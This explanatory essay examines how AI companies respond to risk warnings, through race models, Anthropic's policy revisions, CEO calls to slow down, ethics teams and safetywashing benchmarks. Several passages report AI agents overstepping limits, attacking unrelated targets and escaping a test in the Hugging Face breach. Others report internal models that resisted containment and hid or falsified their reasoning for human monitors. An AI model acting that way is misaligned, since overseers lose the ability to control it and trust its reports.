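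Warnings about AI agents may become more specific too. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in their inputs, and used this to predict how errors would spread through a team. They tested three models in six kinds of team. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed spread (1 would be a perfect ordering), compared with 0.47 for a method that skipped the individual measurements. With results like these, someone giving a warning could at least say which of two designs is more fragile. The method is likely to work best where the designers know all the connections between agents. Agents sometimes find others, as in the Hugging Face incident, where they exchanged messages through a shared software cache.

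People who cannot predict how a connected system will fail can still ask for a limit that works however it fails. Nobody at Knight needed to foresee the missed server or the broken counter to see that an account with a $2 million limit should not hold billions of dollars in shares. If Knight had connected that limit to the router, trading would have stopped early, and the engineers could have looked for the cause while no orders were going out. For a team of agents, the equivalent might be a cap on spending, on the number of agents running, or on how many files they can change before a person reviews the changes. A company gives up much less by adopting such a cap than by abandoning the system, so it has less reason to refuse.

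## Why do companies go ahead with risks they admit?

A cap on what AI agents can spend is cheap, but the heads of AI companies also describe dangers that no cheap limit would remove. In September 2026 the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale leaked. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that the company set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a 38-page essay in January on the damage that superhuman AI could do to civilisation unless people acted quickly.

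Exposure gets much of its force from telling outsiders something only insiders knew. Jack Poulson could tell the public about a search engine that Google was building in secret, but a whistleblower who announced in late 2026 that Anthropic's technology might be catastrophic would have been repeating what the company's prospectus already said. In the launch rule given earlier, the company's estimate of p already includes the danger. A repeated warning adds little to R, what the company loses by going ahead after exposure, because customers, staff and investors have already heard the warning and stayed.

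Admitting a risk also gives a company some legal protection, because an investor who has read the warning in the prospectus will struggle to claim later that the company hid the danger. But a bystander harmed by the technology might cite the same warning as proof that the company knew about the risk.

When a company admits a risk in general terms, there are still particular facts to uncover, such as which test it skipped. The admission also doesn't show that its employees agree. In a comment on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an OpenAI employee guessed that the vast majority of colleagues did not take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, and added that leaders find it hard to make employees believe specific things. This is one person's impression of one company. Even if everyone there believed the warning, competition could still lead them to take the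 risk.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). This s is different from the share of the loss in the launch rule. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

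Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it dislikes losing. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Take two teams, and suppose both know that one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake only by going just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the rival, because that is the chance that its system will work. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

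s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins, which is s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The teams could reach this point by small steps, without either misjudging the danger at any of them. Suppose both start with total safety. The rival can win by dropping just below 0.8, so it does. The leader then cuts its own precautions slightly to get back in front, the rival cuts again, and so on until the leader is at 0.4. The rival stops there because it would have to go below 0.2 to win, and it can get 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind.

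If someone now publishes a warning that the chance of disaster is 60%, the teams learn nothing, because they used that number to make their choices. The following changes would help:

| Lead (Δ) | Rivalry (e) | Minimum safety level for both | Leader's safety level (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | None | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | None | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | None | 0.8 | 20% |
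| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 30% |

The effect of a minimum level of precaution follows from Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions, though they do not analyse one. If neither team may go below 0.5, the leader can go up to 0.7 without being caught by its rival. A minimum of 0.8 would let the leader take every precaution, while one below 0.2 would change nothing.

A warning can matter in this model if it changes how bad the teams think a disaster would be. Because e depends on the loss from a rival's success relative to the loss from a disaster, it falls if a team comes to see disaster as much worse. For a company that cared only about money and expected to go bankrupt if a rival won, e would be 1, and with a lead of 0.2 the chance of disaster would be 80%.

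Nobody has measured Δ or e for real AI companies. The model also assumes that only the winner's system matters and that every precaution slows a company down. But some precautions attract customers, and companies need much less persuading to take those.

### When more information makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which the teams know different amounts about capability. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

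| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In their results, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how strong the rivalry is and how much skill matters. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot.

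These results concern information about who is ahead, and they do not support hiding dangers. But one disclosure can reveal both a danger and who is ahead. An employee who reveals that a company's secret model is hard to control may also reveal how powerful it is, and a rival who learns that the race is close has a reason to hurry.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to what its models could do. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

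On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and risk reports every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the main change was the end of a commitment to hold models back. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word.

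Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies didn't settle the question, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later levels. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

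The race model leaves out the first reason because its teams know the danger exactly. Better evidence might have helped, since Anthropic said that its uncertainty weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. The other two reasons concern politics and what one company can do alone. They may be good reasons to change a promise, but they are not evidence that the danger is smaller than Anthropic thought in 2023. The company did say it had rejected the easier option of defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could comply.

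A promise by one company can be useful in the race model. Suppose the leader in the first example binds itself to total safety. The rival then wins with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%. The leader values this outcome at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as it expects from racing. But once the rival has settled just under 0.8, the leader could win by relaxing its own safety slightly. If the rival expects this, both companies start trimming safety again. The promise therefore works only if the leader cannot take it back, and Anthropic had always planned to revise its policy. It made four more revisions by 8 July, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

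### Four chief executives and a lawsuit

That July, senior employees at several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They called on the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

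On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two main reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

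Within nine hours, SpaceXAI head Elon Musk, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Google DeepMind chair Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that all four companies had endorsed a slower pace.

Amodei proposed that companies continue training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outsiders confirming that they had. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which would give outsiders more information. But limits on the rate of progress, the step most likely to make Anthropic lose its lead, depended on coordination with its competitors, partly with government help.

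Amodei also wrote that democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their companies were ahead of China's, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. This is close to the race model, in which a larger lead allows more safety. A company that believes its lead is small can therefore accept everything in the warning and still conclude that it must hurry.

Khlaaf and West (2025) object in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers cite a supposed race with China to justify accepting more risk, especially in military systems, and then decide for themselves how much is acceptable. They contrast these developers with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. During the real nuclear arms race, Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy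 engineers should estimate the risk and let society decide whether to accept it.

The comparison shows that a country in an arms race can still set safety limits from outside the industry. It is less helpful for judging whether such limits would slow the race. Taking an extra year to build a power station did not give the Soviet Union an advantage in nuclear weapons, but an AI company's commercial product and its entry in the race can be the same model, so delaying one can delay the other.

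Others doubted the chief executives' motives. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead, which is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules but doesn't make the danger less likely.

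On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that the chief executives' public exchange was an illegal agreement among competitors that would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, they do not object if each company decides separately to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they also accept the companies' right to ask for regulation or for an exemption from competition law.

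The plaintiffs have a reasonable concern, since rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly could be protecting their profits. But competition discourages companies from slowing down on their own. Four statements of support on one day don't prove that the companies agreed to do anything. The suit may fail, but it still makes coordination look riskier to a company's lawyers. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

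On 29 September the White House produced a one-page accord that looked more like a minimum safety level. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. It called for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding", Basu reported, and Amodei called it only "a start". In the race model, a minimum helps because the rival cannot go below it. If a company doubts that its rivals will keep a moral promise, it has little reason to act as if they are bound by one.

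### Doubts about unreleased models

By November, the disagreement had spread to the companies' own employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

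The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces. The report also doesn't show that either company had decided to release a model over these objections. Its general message was already familiar, since Anthropic's head of alignment research had publicly repeated Amodei's statement that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The report added details of how the models behaved and some employees' fear that executives would choose profits over safety.

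Neither company rejected the concern in its reply. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. That counts as a delay on the scale of outcomes, though Anthropic did not attribute it to the employees' objections.

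One option under debate was to keep the most capable models inside the companies. This would stop the public from misusing them, but it would still be a deployment decision, and Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". It also wouldn't necessarily slow the race, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Companies would give up a great deal by not using such models at all. An internal version of Claude had already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

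### The case for staying in front

The companies' best argument for going ahead is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have a careful developer among the leaders. Anthropic develops safety methods that others can adopt, and its reputation attracts staff its competitors also want. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the intended effect a "Race to the Top". When new recruits have joined because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

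There is some evidence for this beyond the recruits. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such frameworks. But competitors can also copy a retreat. After the February revision, Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

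Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore drawing its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that it could pursue the safety race even as the second-placed company. Amodei accepts that this would work to some extent, though less powerfully.

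Employees at every competitor can make the same argument. The OpenAI employee quoted earlier reports that colleagues justify their work by saying that someone else would do it otherwise. Another commenter on the same essay considers this reasoning sensible if the company really will use its power well, but worries that people at so many companies believe this of their own. Two careful companies could both be right if a careless third would take their place, but the third company's employees may be just as confident in the argument, and they would be wrong.

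The race model is a partial test of whether a company does good by staying in the race. If there are only two teams and the leader quits, the other has no competitor and can take every precaution, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to zero. But if there is a third team just 0.05 behind the second and the leader quits, the second team can stay ahead only by limiting its safety level to 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. The answer therefore depends on which teams would remain and how close they are to each other.

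Every team in the model also has the same attitude to disaster, whereas the companies assume that some developers care more than others. A rival that doesn't believe in the danger might take few precautions even without competition. Outsiders can judge whether a company really is more careful by looking at what it has given up. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it may have had no choice.

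Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders can hold the company to that only if they know what evidence would change its mind. They knew some of this from the 2023 promise to pause, which tied the decision to capability levels and safeguards that Anthropic had described in advance.

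## How is a warning absorbed into company routine or turned into a product?

A company that admits a danger usually takes steps short of stopping, such as publishing principles, hiring specialists and setting up reviews. It then often launches the product on schedule. Critics call this "ethics washing", which implies that managers set out to fool people. Sociologists noticed the same pattern in other organisations decades ago and explained it without assuming that anyone was lying.

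In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures to look legitimate to outsiders. A school principal may introduce a new teaching policy, for instance, but principals are seldom in the classroom, so teachers may carry on as before. The school may also avoid measuring results too closely, in case they show the policy made no difference. Meyer and Rowan called this gap between formal structure and daily work *decoupling*.

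People can also follow a policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who think this has become more common because outsiders now check whether organisations obey their own rules. This is most likely where results are hard to measure. An AI ethics team could easily complete every review without changing the products much.

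In *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (1999), Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello argue that criticism does change companies, sometimes for the better, but that companies have a lot of say over which criticism they answer and how they profit from the answer. They compared French management books from the 1960s and the 1990s. Around 1968, students and workers attacked companies as rigid and authoritarian. By the 1990s, the books were promoting autonomy, creativity and small project teams. Employers had adopted the demand for freedom and used it to motivate their staff, while many workers lost the job security that trade unions had won.

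Meyer and Rowan would expect a warning about AI to leave the engineers' work mostly unchanged, while Boltanski and Chiapello would expect the work to change in ways that suit the company.

### Inside the ethics teams

Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Many refused, often because of non-disclosure agreements. The interviewees found product teams mostly friendly and willing to help in principle, but had difficulties because of how the companies organised work.

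Launches took priority. Executives set the dates, and product managers controlled the time and money that a team would need to test for bias or relabel its data. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when any serious objection meant a delay. In the launch rule given earlier, C, the cost of holding back, is small early in a product's design and large in the week before release. A late review will therefore usually fail to delay the launch, even if everyone takes it seriously. Interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage.

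Companies also judged their staff by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and harm is hard to express that way. One intern, called James in the study, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw any that was strong enough. Engineers who tried fairness tools wanted to know what score to aim for, 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

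Frequent reorganisations made the ethics workers' job harder. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. The ethics workers had little authority to order changes, so they relied on people they knew, and they could lose some of those allies in each reshuffle.

Some interviewees adapted by changing their vocabulary. One, "Kate", rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This is a sensible way to get a flaw fixed, but it leaves no room to object to having the product at all, and several interviewees recalled cases where the best solution was not to use AI.

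The interviewees' job is to persuade others, and they may overrate what more power would have achieved. Ali and colleagues did not check what happened to the products, but they did contact ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. The study also predates the safety frameworks that AI companies began to publish in late 2023. A few interviewees already worked under a firmer system, with a compulsory assessment at the start of each project and a committee that had to approve sensitive uses, and they mostly liked it.

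### Two disputes at Google

Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru as an example of the personal risk in this work. In 2020 Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote a paper with several colleagues about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They warned about the models' energy use, the prejudices that models pick up from internet text, and people's readiness to assume that a model that writes fluently understands what it writes. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru set conditions for doing so and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. In early December Google ended her employment immediately. The company said it had accepted her resignation, and Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the paper ignored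 too much relevant work, including research on reducing the problems it described.

More than a thousand Google employees signed a protest. In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI researchers under one vice president, Marian Croak, and promised new procedures for sensitive departures. It also fired Mitchell that month, accusing her of breaking its rules on confidential files. In May it presented LaMDA, a large language model built for conversation.

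Google's announced changes did not limit the models the paper discussed, which fits the definition of absorption. But Google did not offer the general public a chatbot based on LaMDA until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become a huge success. Google had its reputation to protect, and worries like those in the paper may also have contributed to its caution, but competition ended any influence they had.

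The other dispute was over military work, on which Google had once given way. In 2018 roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google abandoned it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. That year the company also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed those prohibitions in February 2025. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis later maintained that the principles had not changed, because a project's benefits still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. But without the prohibitions, employees can no longer tell in advance which weapons and surveillance projects the company will refuse.

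Early in 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote a 25-page counterproposal. It would bar the use of Google's AI in weapons that select and attack targets without appropriate human control, and in mass profiling of people not already under investigation. A seven-member body would review military contracts. Management could overrule its decisions, but the company's AI staff would learn of this in a yearly report.

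By Turner's account, Hassabis received the proposal on 1 April and asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate it. They referred Turner to members of their teams, who liked the proposal but expected an answer to take months. Turner never received an assessment. Google signed its agreement at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

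The contract states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto the government's decisions. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, called the wording "meaningless weasel words", according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. The employees' concern made it into the contract but did not limit what the Pentagon could do. Turner resigned over the deal, and the OECD added the case to a database of AI incidents and hazards as *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

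Google told Bloomberg that it had amended an existing contract and that the deal included access to its models through a software interface (API). That does not explain what happened to the proposal. Turner gave the only detailed account, which leaves out private messages, so outsiders can't check it. Turner accepts that there may have been a legitimate complication. Google also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to the proposal's quality. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, while the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing. Still, a review that takes months could not have influenced a contract that Google signed within four weeks.

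Google's internal reviews sometimes have an effect. In February, after an ethics review, the company dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, though it officially cited a lack of resources.

### How a complaint gets smaller

A company can act on part of a warning and ignore the rest. The Gender Shades audit found that face-analysis software failed most often on darker-skinned women. People could reasonably conclude that the software needed more varied training photographs and that the police should not be using it. Adding photographs gives engineers a task with a measurable result, whereas limiting police use loses the company customers.

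In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photographs labelled for features such as skin colour, age and the distances between parts of the face. IBM was responding to a complaint that face recognition was unfair, and wanted to help researchers make it fairer and more accurate. It took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had posted them under licences that allowed reuse, but it did not ask the people in them. Reporters soon found some of those people who were dismayed to be included, and this led to a complaint about privacy.

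The narrower reading had merit, since people can be harmed when the software misreads their faces, and better data can help. But more data could not settle whether the police should have the software. That question remained, and IBM left the market the following year.

Research on AI safety may be narrowing in a similar way. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 383 came from five leading AI companies and the rest from six American universities. The companies increasingly studied how to align and test models before release, and gave less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, persuasion or misinformation.

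Strauss and colleagues suspect commercial motives, because research on a product already on sale can hurt sales or encourage regulators. That is plausible, but universities don't sell chatbots, and their share was only 6%. Strauss and colleagues also stress that outside researchers lack data on how people use the products. The count may miss some of the companies' work, because it leaves out the reports they publish on their new models.

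### When a warning helps to sell

A frightening description of a product can also flatter it. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined *criti-hype* for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", a definition quoted in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel mainly had in mind academics who take a company's boldest claims about a new technology, turn them into risks, and win grants to study them. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises a later essay in which Vinsel complained that such researchers prefer studying technologies that hardly anyone uses yet to studying ones that are already hurting people.

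Companies can turn warnings about their own products into a selling point. Some people suspected OpenAI of this in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages and cited the danger of misuse. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, sees the same thing in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI described models so capable and persistent that they escaped a test and broke into another company. It then brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted customers access to the same models for defence.

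Klonick does not think OpenAI staged the breach, and accepts that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication, but objects that the story leads to the wrong remedy. Congress should demand a kill switch if the machine was too powerful, but audits, incident reports and liability for the damage if the company lowered its own safeguards and built a leaky test environment. The distinction is useful, but the remedies are compatible. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress unveiled the day after OpenAI's disclosure, would require companies both to report safety incidents and to build an off switch.

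Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies draw attention to enormous future dangers. In Kayser-Bril's view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. American cigarette companies, by contrast, asked for more research when scientists linked smoking to disease. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised American companies' voluntary rules. Months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

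This sequence fits the accusation, but it doesn't show that the talk of extinction caused the retreat. The Act that the Union adopted in 2024 included extra duties for developers of the most powerful models, so concern about larger dangers also brought the companies some regulation. The tobacco comparison also has a weakness, because cigarette makers cast doubt on a real danger, while AI executives are announcing one. If the danger from AI is real, the executives are right about it, even if they gain by saying so.

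How far a company's warning can be trusted depends partly on what the company gains from it. If OpenAI would call a model dangerously capable whether or not it was, the statement is not evidence, and people need to find evidence elsewhere. In the Hugging Face case, it came from the victim, which had recorded tens of thousands of automated actions and publicly attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

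### Safety scores that rise by themselves

A company can answer a warning with a test score, and the score may improve for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this could happen. The title is their word for presenting general improvements in a model as progress on safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general ability,

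G = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is how far the model is above or below average on one of 12 ability tests, in standard deviations. The weights, w, spread the models out as much as possible, given that their squares add up to 1. G captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results on these tests. Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between G and the score on each safety test, as a percentage (−100% would mean the exact reverse order).

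| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
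| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests closely tracked general ability. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A developer could raise its ETHICS or TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model. But that model would probably do worse on the last two tests, so Ren and colleagues deny that more capable models are automatically safer.

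The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is overconfident, being right 90% of the time but always reporting 99%. A common measure, the Brier score, adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to c(1 − c), where c is the share of correct answers. The first model scores 0.24 and the second about 0.10. Lower is better, so the overconfident model gets the better score. A measure that uses only the gap favors the first model, which gets a perfect zero. Among real language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and results on the Brier score, but only 20.1% for a measure based on the gap.

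These correlations show that companies could easily safetywash, but not that they do. Ren and colleagues give one example, in which Google DeepMind presented its score on a version of a bias test as a safety result, although that version mainly measures question-answering. A score that rises with ability can still reflect a real benefit, since a chatbot that gives fewer false answers about medicine is safer to use, whatever caused the improvement. But a higher score is poor evidence that the company responded to a warning, because the score would probably have risen anyway.

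Tests of newer models have produced different results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone models are to unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general quality. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 through four tests of AI agents. The three tests with the widest coverage ranked the same 18 models in different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' work, it correctly identified only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18.

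Wang and colleagues point out that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, which may make a weak model look safer than it is. R-Judge is flawed in a different way, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's main measure and beat five of the 21 models with valid results. The tests examine different behaviour, so their disagreement doesn't discredit any of them, but it does let a company choose the test on which its model looks best.

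Even an honestly chosen score may be a poor guide to harm in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. In one of its examples, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. But in a sample of real conversations, sexual requests were more than 100 times as common as those about self-harm. Combining the failure rates with these frequencies suggests that the model would comply with sexual requests about 800 times as often as with requests about self-harm. One bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage, though, and only 36 of the 210 tests distinguished between levels of severity.

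### Audits, guardrails and bug reports

Warnings also help sell products and services. Consultancies sell audits, and software firms sell *guardrails*, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Many companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. These arrangements can turn a vague warning into a task with a budget, but they also give the company that pays some control over the warning. It can limit what an auditor examines, and a researcher who accepts a reward for reporting a flaw may have to keep quiet about the flaw.

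Clients do not always follow the advice they pay for. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that were not implemented. The figure is a share of auditors, not of recommendations, so an auditor with just one unimplemented recommendation would count.

A guardrail can work as advertised and still increase total harm. Suppose it halves the chance of a serious failure at each company that uses an AI agent, but also reassures enough companies to triple the number using one. The expected number of failures then rises by half. The additional companies also get the benefits of the agent, so the overall result may still be good, but a regulator who looked only at the failure rate per company would miss the increase. Strauss and colleagues found little published research on how widely or how well developers install guardrails, so nobody can yet do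 this calculation with real data.

A company that sells protection against AI failures has a reason to exaggerate both the danger and how well its product works. The product may still work, since people who sell smoke alarms also profit from the fear of fire, and the alarms save lives. A buyer can address the conflict of interest by having someone else test the product, preferably with attacks the seller has not seen.

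### What would count as reform

Many of the ethics workers saw computer security and privacy as encouraging examples, because companies already had formal checks for both. An AI safety team that looks powerless today might be at an early stage of gaining similar checks. Announcements of reform are not enough to show that this is happening, since Bromley and Powell expect decoupled organisations to reform repeatedly.

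The team's record of decisions is more useful. Suppose it has reviewed 40 launches and stopped none. If it were able and willing to stop one launch in ten, there would be only about a 1.5% chance of it stopping none. Either the team hardly ever uses its power or engineers fix problems before the review. An outsider could tell which by comparing the plans engineers first submitted with the products the company released. Slow reform should also show up over several years as earlier reviews, more changes to products and fewer failures for a given amount of use.

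How long the changes last also matters. Google's published list of forbidden uses lasted less than seven years, though in 2019 an observer could fairly have described the list and the cancellation of a military contract as reform. A better test of a rule is whether the company keeps it when a valuable customer objects or competitors abandon theirs.

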